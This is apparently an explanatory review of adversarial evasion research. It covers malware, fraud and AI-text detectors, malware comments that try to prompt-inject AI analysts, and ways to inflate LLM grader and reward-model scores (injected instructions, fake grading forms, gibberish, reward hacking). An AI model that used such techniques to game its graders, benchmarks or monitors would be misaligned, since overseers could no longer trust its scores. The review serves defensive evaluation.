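| The static model only | About 75% |
| The signatures only | About 25% |
| The signatures and the static model | About 25% |

Attackers who knew the static model did no visibly better at this stage, but when they knew the signatures, the share of files stopped here fell by two-thirds. Later stages could still catch files that got past the signatures, so the detector as a whole stopped a larger share than this stage alone.

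The 75% is surprisingly high, because the signatures correctly classified only about 13% of the ordinary test files. Even if all of those were malicious, they would make up less than a third of the malware in the test. The content added by the attacks probably raised the detection rate. Some of it came from ordinary programs, and Ponte and colleagues note that it sometimes matched a signature. An attack designed only to lower a model's score can therefore make a file easier to detect by other means.

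The standard version sends most harmless files through all three stages, which takes an average of at least four seconds per file. In faster versions, the static model makes the final decision whenever it is confident. One of these caught about 96% of ordinary malware at an FPR of about 1%, but an attacker who fooled its static model could often avoid the emulator. Its dynamic model, trained on the fewest records, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The standard version was the most robust against nearly every kind of attacker. Tests on unaltered malware would not have shown how much less robust the faster version was.

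Attacks also slowed the detectors. Added content makes feature extraction take longer, and files that fool the early stages go on to the emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file. An attacker could therefore make a detector less useful even when it eventually catches the file.

These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The attacks allowed up to 500 trials per file, and running the emulator after every trial could have taken more than an hour per file. Ponte and colleagues therefore built their files against the detector's early stages, or a substitute for them, and tested only the finished files on the whole detector. An attacker able to test the whole detector throughout could use every file that succeeded this way and keep searching when a file failed. The measured loss is thus a lower bound on the loss to such an attacker, provided that the altered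 files still work. The researchers also did not try to disguise what the malware does once it runs, so none of the attacks targeted the dynamic model directly.

Nasr and colleagues found a weak stage in Gmail's malware detector, which millions of people depend on. Gmail first checks attachments against simple signatures, then identifies each file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type, such as PDF. The software that identified file types included Magika, a neural network that Google had also released publicly with the same weights. By changing 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers made Magika misidentify the file's type in 90% of cases, so that the file would go to the wrong scanner.

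The 90% applies to Magika alone. The researchers also showed that some altered files could get past the entire Gmail system, working with Gmail's engineers and sending malware only to themselves. They present this as a proof of concept, not a success rate. Google has since deployed a more robust version of Magika, but a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it 20% of the time. Magika did not determine whether files were malicious, so testing only Gmail's malware scanners would have missed the weakness.

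### What antivirus products have missed

Field evidence is harder to interpret, because a fully successful evasion leaves no record. Joyce and colleagues observed some temporary evasions by tracking files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They identified 6,315 malicious files that every product missed at first, but that five or more unrelated products flagged when the files were rescanned at least 30 days later.

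This number can't be converted into a miss rate, because the researchers limited how many ordinary malicious files they included each week. The method also excludes the most successful evasions, because the researchers labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it even in the later scan.

The missed files were also difficult for a new detector. Joyce and colleagues trained one on the EMBER2024 data, and it caught 94.48% of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 1%. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises how many alarms are correct as the detector catches more malware, was 0.997 on the ordinary test but 0.572 on the missed files.

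Part of this fall comes from the smaller share of malware in the test, which lowers precision. Half of the ordinary test files were malicious, compared with about 2% when the researchers combined the missed files with harmless ones. A fairer comparison uses 2,709 files from malware families that were absent from the training data. These files made up less than 1% of that test, which should have lowered the area further, yet the area was 0.899. The files that antivirus products had missed were therefore harder to detect than files from new families.

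Joyce and colleagues did not establish why the products missed this malware. Some malware writers may have adjusted their code until it passed, while others may have written something new enough to match no signature. It is therefore unknown how many of these confirmed detection failures involved someone manipulating a score.

Researchers have deliberately evaded commercial products as well. Košťál and Jureček collect the success rates that the developers of several attack programs reported:

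| Attack program | EMBER or other public models | Commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 74% to 97% | 32% to 48% |
| MalwareTotal | 98.7% | 92.6% and 98.5% |
| GAMMA, in MalwareTotal's tests | 74.3% | 17.3% and 14.9% |
| AMG | 53.8% | 2.3% on average |

Only the MalwareTotal and GAMMA rows are directly comparable, because both attacks faced the same two products under similar conditions. AMG learned which changes to make by attacking EMBER, but this training didn't help against commercial products, where choosing among the same changes at random succeeded 11.7% of the time. Similarly, random changes outperformed the trained version of an earlier program on one set of malware. They reduced the median number of products that flagged a file from 54 to 16 out of 65, while the trained version reduced it to 26.

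MalwareTotal's results show that some leading products can also lose almost all their effectiveness. Košťál and Jureček may therefore have observed resistance partly because they aimed their attacks at research models rather than at the products.

### Fraud detection

Fraudsters face limits similar to malware authors'. They can choose some details of a transaction, but the system fills in others, such as a customer's past borrowing. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) adapted three attacks from image research, including HopSkipJump, to these conditions.

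The researchers first used a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as fraud. Their model flagged any application with a risk score above 0.192. Fraud models often need low thresholds because genuine transactions far outnumber fraudulent ones, which pulls all the scores down. The standard attack software used a threshold of 0.5 and stopped once a score fell below it. Those scores were still above 0.192, so every attack failed. When the researchers supplied the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time.

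But many of the altered applications were impossible. With HopSkipJump, 87% of the values were invalid, such as a fraction in a yes-or-no field. Cartella and colleagues then required valid values and ruled out changes to fields such as age and credit history, and the attacks still succeeded every time. One attack changed the stated status of the applicant's current account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, enough for approval. A lender that verified the statement could still reject the application, so a 100% success rate against the model does not mean that every loan would be approved.

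People often review suspicious transactions, so the researchers also penalized the attack for changing fields that a reviewer would probably check. For one attack, this reduced those changes from 592 to 214 across all applications. Reviewers would have had fewer clues, although no reviewer took part in the test.

The most informative result comes from a working fraud detection system. Cartella and colleagues built altered transactions against a substitute model and submitted 44 of them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transactions, but automatically accepted only six, or 13.6%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, from about 6% to 27%. The researchers assumed that an attacker could obtain the training data to build the substitute, which would be difficult for most outsiders. However, they stopped altering transactions once the substitute's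 score reached its threshold, and they expected that aiming for a lower score would work better.

The details of that system are confidential, so nobody else can repeat the test. The test does show that an attack can transfer to a deployed system, although most of the transactions that received lower risk scores were still not approved automatically.

### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Security companies increasingly use language models to read suspicious code, and some malware authors now put messages to those models in their code. The messages are meant to make the model classify the file as harmless or stop reading it, and they have no effect when the program runs.

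In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described an early example of malware containing a message to AI models. It was apparently a prototype, and the message failed against the models the company tried. Others have since used the technique in real attacks. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traced it through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest sample contained a comment, addressed to AI tools, that the script was harmless. At least four other groups or individuals copied that comment word for word into nine more scripts.

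In September 2026, the security company ESET reported another case, in which a Russia-aligned group attacking a target in Ukraine had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in a script's comments. A language model that refused the request might also have stopped examining the code below it. ESET found the request in a real attack but did not report that it had fooled any product.

Measurements of how well such messages work come from the defenders' own tests. In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes an experiment prompted by scripts found on the company's network, many of them for VPN and proxy connections. Its researchers inserted similar messages into 100 malicious or abusive scripts and had seven language models judge them. Average detection was 67.3% without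 the messages and 53.3% under the conditions that worked best for the attacker. When the messages took up a large part of a script, detection rose to 99%, because the models treated the repeated assurances as a sign of fraud.

The drop of 14 points may overstate the effect of the messages, because script size probably accounts for some of the drop. It comes from cases where the messages made up only a small part of the script, which happens most easily in large scripts, and Cloudflare found that the models did far worse on very large scripts even without any messages.

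These reports show that attackers are trying to manipulate AI analysts and that individual models can be fooled. They don't include a confirmed case in which a message let malware through a company's full defences. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined a much broader group of 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, including ones that merely used an AI product's name. Only 12 had reached computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, whose products blocked all of them.

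### Do real attackers need gradients?

Some researchers argue that the attacks in academic papers have little to do with real crime. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who brought together people from industry and universities and could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for detectors of network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and normally can't query it, and many features of network traffic depend on one another, which limits the changes an attacker can make. According to the paper, simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical.

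The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a defender who finds an altered file can rarely tell whether the attacker used gradients, trial and error or guesswork, and may never find the files that got through. Access to the detector is also easier in some settings than the argument assumes. Ponte and colleagues point out that antivirus companies install signatures and models on customers' computers, where an attacker may be able to extract them.

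Nasr and colleagues accept that a gradient attack is rarely the easiest option for criminals, but offer Gmail as an exception. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner is normally laborious. Because the weights of Magika, the model that determines which scanner a file goes to, are public, an attacker could instead use a standard gradient method to send the file to the wrong scanner. Whether a gradient attack is the easiest option therefore depends partly on what a company publishes.

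For many malware and fraud detectors, whether an attacker can use gradients hardly affects how much effectiveness is lost. EMBER's decision trees have no useful gradients, yet repeated trials got nearly every file they had caught past them. Random changes outperformed trained attacks in two of the tests on commercial products. A company that tests its detector only against gradient attacks could therefore miss the simple methods that criminals are more likely to use.

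## How much do text classifiers lose, including detectors of AI-written text?

An altered text has to keep its meaning, just as altered malware has to keep working. A spammer can surround an advertisement with innocent words, but someone who wants an abusive comment to pass a moderation filter, or an AI-written essay to pass as a student's own work, usually needs the whole text to read naturally and still make the same point.

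### Changing a text without changing its meaning

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. An image attack can move a pixel by one brightness step in the direction the gradient indicates. If an attacker did the same to a token's numbers, the result would almost never match any real token. Attackers therefore replace whole tokens, often by trying several replacements and keeping the one that moves the score furthest.

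Suppose a simple classifier uses invented word weights to judge whether film reviews are positive. A reviewer calls the plot "predictable" (−0.9) and the acting "poor" (−1.2), and the weights of the other words add up to zero. The total score is −2.1, which gives an 11% probability that the review is positive. Replacing "poor" with "wanting" (+0.1) raises the probability to 31%, and also replacing "predictable" with "familiar" (+0.6) raises it to 67%. The classifier is now wrong, because the review is slightly milder but still unfavourable. Replacing "poor" with "superb" would raise the score more, but the attack would fail because the review would then praise the acting.

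Word substitution of this kind is one of several methods. Character changes, such as misspellings, leave the words recognisable to a reader but give the model different tokens. The least visible ones use homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "e". Rewriting whole sentences may change nearly every token while keeping the meaning the same. Attackers can also add text, such as the instruction to the detector in Biswas's tests of prompt injection.

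### How detectors of AI-written text compute a score

A trained detector is a neural network trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, and it returns the probability that a text is AI-written. RADAR is a trained detector that was also trained on the output of a paraphrasing model. A statistical detector needs no labelled examples because it uses an existing language model to measure how predictable the words are, and AI-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Fast-DetectGPT compares the likelihood of the text's words with that of alternatives the model could have generated. Binoculars compares how unpredictable the text is for one model with how unpredictable one model's predictions are for another. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the AI provider deliberately added to the text. In the KGW scheme, the provider's model is adjusted to use tokens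 from a "green" list more often, and the detector counts the green tokens.

Rewriting can weaken a watermark enough that the detector misses the text. If half of all tokens are green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 100 green ones, and a threshold of 117 gives a false positive rate of about 1%. A marked text with 140 green tokens is well above the threshold. If a paraphraser without the watermark replaces three-quarters of the tokens, about 35 of the original green tokens remain and about 75 of the new tokens are green. The total is then about 110, which is below the threshold.

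### The RAID benchmark

Companies often advertised accuracies of 99% or more for their detectors, but few had tested them on shared data. In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced a shared dataset of more than six million texts from 11 language models, covering eight genres and 11 kinds of attack. They tested 12 detectors with thresholds set for a 5% FPR. The table gives the TPR, in per cent, for six detectors under four attacks.

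| Detector | No attack | Homoglyphs | Synonyms | Misspellings | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0 | 9.3 | 96.5 | 78.6 | 96.7 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 37.7 | 43.5 | 78.0 | 80.3 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 59.3 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| GLTR | 62.6 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 59.8 | 47.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 56.7 | 21.3 | 79.4 | 39.5 | 72.9 |

Homoglyphs nearly disabled Originality but hardly affected GPTZero. Synonyms did the most damage to the two statistical detectors, Binoculars and GLTR, probably because an unusual synonym makes a text less predictable. The same attack improved detection by RoBERTa-Large, which was trained to recognise text from GPT-2. Dugan and colleagues suggest that the models used to choose synonyms and write paraphrases were of the same generation as GPT-2 and had similar training data, so their changes made the text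 more like GPT-2's.

The attackers in this test knew nothing about the detectors and had one attempt, so an attacker who could check the scores would probably lower detection rates further. Detectors also failed without any attack. A repetition penalty, an ordinary setting that discourages a model from reusing words, lowered TPR by up to 38 points. On news articles, Binoculars detected all the texts generated by GPT-4 with one group of settings but only 0.1% of those generated by Mistral with another.

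Later detectors did much better on the same data. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, by Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, describes a 2025 contest in which several entrants caught more than 99% of AI texts at a 5% false positive rate. The entrants had trained their detectors on text from the same genres and language models as the test.

RAID still has a public leaderboard, and companies use it in their marketing. Trinka (2026) announced in July that its detector ranked first for academic text, including under 12 attacks. GPTZero reports that every detector in its comparison caught less AI text under attack, but that its own detector kept its rank. RAID's creators had warned that developers would tune their detectors to its tests, even without training on its data. A high rank is therefore better evidence of how well a detector handles the attacks included in RAID than of how well it handles new ones.

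### Commercial detectors in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on texts of about 500 words. The 495 human-written passages came from 99 authors and predated ChatGPT. Three recent language models wrote 297 passages from a plain request, and another 297 after reading five passages by the author they had to imitate.

The detectors missed at most 1% of the plainly requested passages. They missed 10% (Pangram), 11% (GPTZero) and 18% (Originality) of the imitations, and 24% to 29% of the imitations in scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, and Originality flagged 4%. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on the imitations from 10% to 6%. Imitation requires no access to a detector and no rewriting, so a fairly casual user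 could cause these losses.

Detectors can lose far more accuracy when someone deliberately searches for their weaknesses. In Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist exploited a weakness in Pangram, which then labelled AI text as human 86% of the time in a set of 588 samples. The set was built to exploit that weakness, so the figure is not a general miss rate. The journalist was still fairly impressed by how well Pangram withstood attacks overall.

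### Paraphrasing with a detector as guide

Paraphrasing alone is an unreliable attack, as the RAID results show. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector to guide the paraphrasing. A language model rewrites the text one token at a time, proposing several likely next tokens at each step. The detector scores the text with each candidate added, and the attack keeps the one that gets the most human-like score. The attack needs the detector's scores but not its gradients.

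They tested eight detectors, most of them on 2,000 human and 2,000 AI texts. For the two watermark detectors, they generated new texts with watermarks. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR), in per cent, at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), with RoBERTa-Large as the guide.

| Detector | Type | No attack | Plain paraphrase | Guided paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | Trained | 16.3 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
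| RoBERTa-Base | Trained | 18.2 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| MAGE | Trained | 76.8 | 61.6 | 14.2 |
| RADAR | Trained | 12.4 | 14.0 | 4.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Statistical | 32.3 | 32.6 | 0.3 |
| GLTR | Statistical | 17.4 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| KGW | Watermark | 100.0 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Unigram | Watermark | 99.9 | 60.9 | 29.4 |

Guided paraphrasing reduced the detectors' true positive rate (TPR), the share of AI-written texts they caught, by a relative 87.88% on average, compared with 30.27% for plain paraphrasing. The average TPR fell from 47% to 8% under guided paraphrasing, though five of the detectors had caught less than a third of the AI texts before the attack. Fast-DetectGPT lost 98.96% of its detections and RADAR lost 64.49%, but RADAR had caught only one text in eight to begin with.

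Plain paraphrasing made AI text easier for RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT to detect. The paper's abstract reports relative increases in TPR of 8.57% and 15.03%, but the figures in the table correspond to 13% and 1%. The effect is clearer in the AUCs, which rose from 0.767 to 0.881 for RADAR and from 0.666 to 0.873 for Fast-DetectGPT. The reason may be that the paraphrasing model, which was newer than the models that wrote the originals, made their text more predictable. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, averaged 14.9 for the original AI texts, 15.0 for the human ones and 9.3 for the plain paraphrases. When the paraphrasing was guided, perplexity stayed at 14.3, close to the human level.

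Cheng and colleagues explain the transfer between detectors by arguing that every good detector has to learn what human writing looks like to avoid false alarms, so they all end up with a similar picture of it. Text that moves towards one detector's picture therefore moves towards the others'. The results for the trained and statistical detectors fit this explanation, and the average reduction was above 80% with each of the four guides the team tried.

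It doesn't explain the losses of the watermark detectors, which count green tokens and don't model human writing. Most of their losses came from token replacement. Plain paraphrasing cut KGW's true positive rate from 100% to 29.5%, and three rounds cut it to 15.5%, nearly as low as the guided attack did.

GPT-4o rated the quality of the guided paraphrases at 4.48 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.75 for the plain ones. No people rated them, so the drop in quality is less certain than the drop in detection.

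### Light and heavy rewriting

A model that rewrites a text adds its own patterns, which can help a detector even as the original patterns disappear. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) tested this in *Detecting the Machine*. They used a small language model, with no detector guiding it, to rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections. A light rewrite varied the sentence lengths and made the tone less formal. A heavy rewrite then removed typical AI phrasing and allowed minor grammatical lapses.

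Light rewriting raised AUC in nine of the researchers' ten combinations of detector and text collection. In the tenth, the AUC of DistilBERT, a small trained detector, fell from 0.990 to 0.951, an exception to the researchers' conclusion that light rewriting never made the text harder to detect. Heavy rewriting lowered the AUC to 0.857 and cut the share of AI texts that DistilBERT flagged from 99.5% to 67.5%. A larger detector, RoBERTa, flagged 91% of the same heavily rewritten texts.

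These shares depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5 rather than a fixed FPR, which can make a useless detector look strong. Another detector, DeBERTa, flagged 91.5% of heavily rewritten texts in the second collection. But it also gave human texts an average score of 0.85, and its AUC was 0.59, not much better than guessing.

### Facts lost in rewriting

Companies sell rewriting tools, often called humanizers, that are meant to make AI text pass as human. Wang, Zhu and Chen checked whether the rewritten text was still accurate in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026). They ran a program over the output of 11 commercial tools to find changed or missing numbers, names and quoted passages. Of the 33 source texts, 20 contained at least one of these.

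Each tool altered at least one such item in 35% to 65% of these texts. Many of the changes reworded quotations that nobody had said, such as sample sentences for a job application, and these changes need not make a text false. The range was 11% to 58% when only numbers and names were counted. Each percentage is based on about 20 texts, and only AI systems checked the program's accuracy. In the second check, 26 of 31 flagged changes were judged to be real.

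A rewrite that evades a detector but contains a wrong figure may be of little use, like altered malware that no longer runs. The researchers found no clear relation between how well a tool evaded detectors and how well it kept facts, although 11 tools are too few to rule one out. The tool whose output looked most human to commercial detectors altered facts in 65% of the texts, compared with 55% for the tool whose output looked least human. A freely available rewriting model kept at least 97% of numbers and names in a different set of texts, from US government agencies, so heavy losses may be avoidable.

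### When a model rewrites a person's text

The original texts so far were written by machines. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, also tested human texts reworded by a language model. They started with 1,800 human texts. Each of four language models wrote new texts on the same topics, rewrote its own texts, and rewrote the human ones. The instructions asked for a faithful rewrite and didn't mention detectors. The table gives TPR at 1% FPR, in per cent.

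| Detector | AI text | AI text, rewritten by AI | Human text, rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2 | 78.3 | 30.8 |
| Binoculars | 93.5 | 83.0 | 15.1 |
| RADAR | 66.8 | 64.6 | 12.2 |

A language model chose the final wording in all three columns, but the detectors caught far fewer of the texts that a person had originally written. Some human patterns may survive the rewriting. The models also changed the human texts more than their own, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a text's origin from the effect of how much it was rewritten.

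Wang and colleagues found an even larger failure with newer models. They took 38 passages from 2026 by two US agencies and had two recent models rewrite them in a stereotypically AI-like style. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they usually rated the rewrite as more human than the original. The researchers also asked Jev, a general-purpose model, who had written each text. Its AUC was 0.94 on a set of 92 passages that included these 38, but at a threshold of 0.5 it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

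Whether a detector is wrong to miss an AI rewrite of a human text depends on what the detector is for. Perrone and Romano separate the origin of the content from the origin of the wording. If a university forbids students to submit AI-generated wording, Binoculars missed 84.9% of the rewritten human texts. If the university allows students to polish their own drafts with AI, Binoculars wrongly flagged 15.1% of them, far above the 1% for which its threshold was set. A threshold that flagged more of these texts would reduce the misses under the first rule but increase the false flags under the second. No detector can satisfy both rules with one score, and a benchmark that labels every text with any AI involvement as "AI" applies the stricter rule.

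False accusations are a particular concern. Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors in any disciplinary setting, partly because earlier research found them biased against non-native English speakers.

### Is there a limit to detection?

Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work by Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and others, who argued that even the best possible detector must trade missed AI texts against false alarms. The size of the problem depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Let D be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so

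TPR ≤ FPR + D

and, adding up over all thresholds,

AUC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2

If D is 0.2, no detector can catch more than 21% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, or have an AUC above 0.68. Better training can't raise these limits, because they come from the texts.

However, the formula doesn't establish that D is small, and longer texts can make it larger. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones. If this is the only difference, D is 0.2 for a single sentence. With texts of 100 independent sentences, a detector that flags any text with the phrase in at least 52 sentences will catch about 96% of AI texts at an FPR of about 1%. Real sentences from one author are not independent, so a real detector would need more of them.

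An attacker can respond by making each AI sentence more like a human one. If rewriting lowers the share of AI sentences with the phrase from 60% to 45%, the same detector catches only about 10% of AI texts. Guided paraphrasing has a similar effect, but it makes text look human only by the measures that detectors use. In Cheng and colleagues' test, RoBERTa-Large usually scored the guided paraphrases as more human than real human writing, with an AUC of 0.147. The paraphrases therefore still differed considerably from human writing, and a detector trained on them might learn to recognise them.

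The limit also assumes that the detector has only the text. Krishna and colleagues (2023, cited in Perrone and Romano) proposed retrieval, in which the provider stores everything its model writes and searches the store for passages with a similar meaning. The search can still match a paraphrase to the original if it keeps the meaning. But the provider has to keep the records, and no such store exists for models that people run on their own computers.

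## How far can the scores of language-model graders be pushed?

A language-model grader estimates how good an answer is, rather than who wrote it, as a detector of AI-written text does. Language models now grade student work, rank chatbots on public leaderboards, and score the practice answers used to train other models. Whoever writes the answer usually benefits from a high score.

### How a language model grades

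The operator gives the grader a fixed set of instructions, the question and the answer, and sometimes a reference answer for comparison. The grader then returns one of three things:

- A verdict of right or wrong. If the grader replies with a single word, the underlying score is the logit for "no" minus the logit for "yes", and the threshold is zero.
- A mark on a scale, such as 1 to 10. Some graders calculate it from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. An answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points out of a total of 10 gets 0.7.
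- A choice between two answers. Leaderboards often rank chatbots by their win rate, the share of comparisons they win against a fixed rival.

A reward model works differently. Engineers train it on people's preferences between answers until it gives each answer a single number, with no verdict or explanation. A spam score matters only if it crosses a threshold, but a reward model's score is itself the product, because it steers the training of another model. In a common training method, the model being trained writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage:

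advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a high advantage more likely. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, but the grader gives one of them a score of 1 and the rest 0. That answer gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it were the only correct answer in the group.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a grader's score into three parts:

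score = true quality + bias + noise

A grader's bias, such as a preference for long answers, affects scores even when nobody is trying to exploit it. A manipulator writes answers to increase this effect. Training can also increase it unintentionally, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Wrong answers accepted as correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave graders ten replies that contained no answer. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one. The graders saw the question and the correct answer, and had to decide whether the reply matched. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they accepted these replies, across five sets of questions. The worst-case figure is for a single reply on a single set. The first column gives each grader's accuracy on VerifyBench,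 a public test with ordinary answers.

| Grader | Accuracy on ordinary answers | False acceptances, average | False acceptances, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94.2 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5 | 80.6 | 95.1 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o graded ordinary answers with almost equal accuracy, so a test using only those answers would not have revealed that Qwen2.5-72B accepted more than four times as many empty replies.

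*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) automated the search for such replies. Its program starts with words to which the grader assigns high probability and keeps short strings that turn a "no" into a "yes". The study tested six open graders on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that worked. That figure assumes an attacker who can try the whole collection, which in one case contained 936 strings. The median string worked for 30.3% of questions by itself.

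These strings replaced the entire answer. When the researchers instead added them to the end of a wrong solution, which is more realistic, the average rate was 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics grader, 27.5% for a small Llama model, and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma graders.

### Inflated marks

A student can add instructions to an answer without knowing anything about the grader. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Important You should give me full credits!*, using 30 questions with 100 real student answers each. They added instructions to award full marks written by people, instructions refined by another language model, or 32 invented examples of answers that received full marks. Averaged over five graders, the additions raised the mark by any amount in 56.9% of cases.

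Invented examples worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its scores in fewer than 10% of cases when given either kind of instruction, but in up to 72% of cases, depending on the subject, when given invented examples. Refining the attacks automatically worked less well than writing them by hand, apparently because a score alone doesn't show why an attempt failed.

Results also depend on what is being graded. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), inserted instructions made GPT-4o-mini raise its score for 96.43% of initially low-scoring papers from the NeurIPS 2022 conference, but only 25.84% of those from ICLR 2025.

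An attacker can also raise scores without using instructions, by exploiting a grader's bias toward certain styles. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, used a program that chooses among eight kinds of edit, such as changing the length or tone, and learns from the scores which edits work. With 25 tries per answer, it raised scores by 1 to 2 points on a nine-point scale and succeeded on more than 65% of answers.

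Most of this gain may not require any learning. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed research papers, the program raised the average score from 5.28 to 7.44. Choosing among the same edits at random raised it to 7.18, and repeated general rewriting raised it to 6.59. Some edits may also have made the papers better to read. The researchers used a language model to check that the meaning stayed the same, but that doesn't rule out improvements in the writing.

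### Changed rankings

Small changes in scores can reorder a leaderboard. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program with no ability could reach the top. This "null model" gave the same uninformative text in reply to every question. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a version of GPT-4 compared the null model's replies to 805 questions with real answers.

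Text that only praised itself won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers also wrote text that imitated the layout of the grading form, so that the grader judged a fake comparison instead of the real one. This text won 76.8% of comparisons after the benchmark's adjustment for answer length. Adding a string found by random search raised the figure to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot at the time. The researchers developed the string on other questions, so they didn't need to see the benchmark's questions.

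The adjustment for length, which is meant to correct an ordinary bias, raised the cheat's win rate, which was 76.9% without it. The null model's text was short, so the benchmark compensated for a disadvantage the model didn't have. The same approach scored 9.55 out of 10 on the MT-Bench benchmark, where the best verified chatbot scored 8.96. All these results come from a GPT-4 version released in November 2023, and newer graders may be harder to confuse.

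An attacker can also change a ranking by challenging the grader's verdict. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that graders gave stable verdicts when asked repeatedly, but often reversed them when someone challenged them, especially someone who claimed authority. This attack works only where the attacker can reply to the grader.

### Reward models that prefer gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test. They trained a language model to score highly, using only the reward model's scores. Before scoring, they replaced each token the language model wrote with another according to a fixed, random code, so the reward model received meaningless text and the language model learned which meaningless text scored best.

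GPT-5's answers to 100 test questions had an average score of 17.48. The gibberish averaged 43.78, and all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.42, so the reward model doesn't simply give high scores to unfamiliar text. An ordinary training run is unlikely to produce this particular gibberish, because it has no scrambling step and usually penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, a penalty the researchers had switched off.

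Readable answers can exploit reward models too. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs consisting of a good answer and one designed to exploit the scoring. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 67.53% to 84.07% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. One model preferred the good answer in only 21.43% of pairs where the other answer had its expressions of uncertainty removed.

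### Transfer between graders

Some attacks work on graders that the attacker never used. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports transfer rates of 50.5% to 62.6% between open models. Li, Wu and Liu tested strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model. The reward model gave at least 4 out of 5 to 80.9% of bad answers with the strings, compared with 37.7% without them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) found that, for graders that process images, image changes developed on small open models also raised scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

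Style attacks transfer poorly between graders. Yang and colleagues found that all their graders favoured longer answers and italics but differed on other features, such as special characters. Imitating the grading form also transfers poorly. The text that won 76.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 won 2.9% with Llama-3-8B and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B, although a separate random search for each Llama model raised both win rates to about 95%.

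### Newer graders and ordinary biases

The most recent large models are much better at ignoring text addressed to the grader. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) added a note to the worse answer in each of 300 pairs, claiming that somebody had verified that answer. All the graders had instructions to ignore such claims. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts by Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, or about one to six verdicts each. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, probably because it treated the note as a sign of a bad answer.

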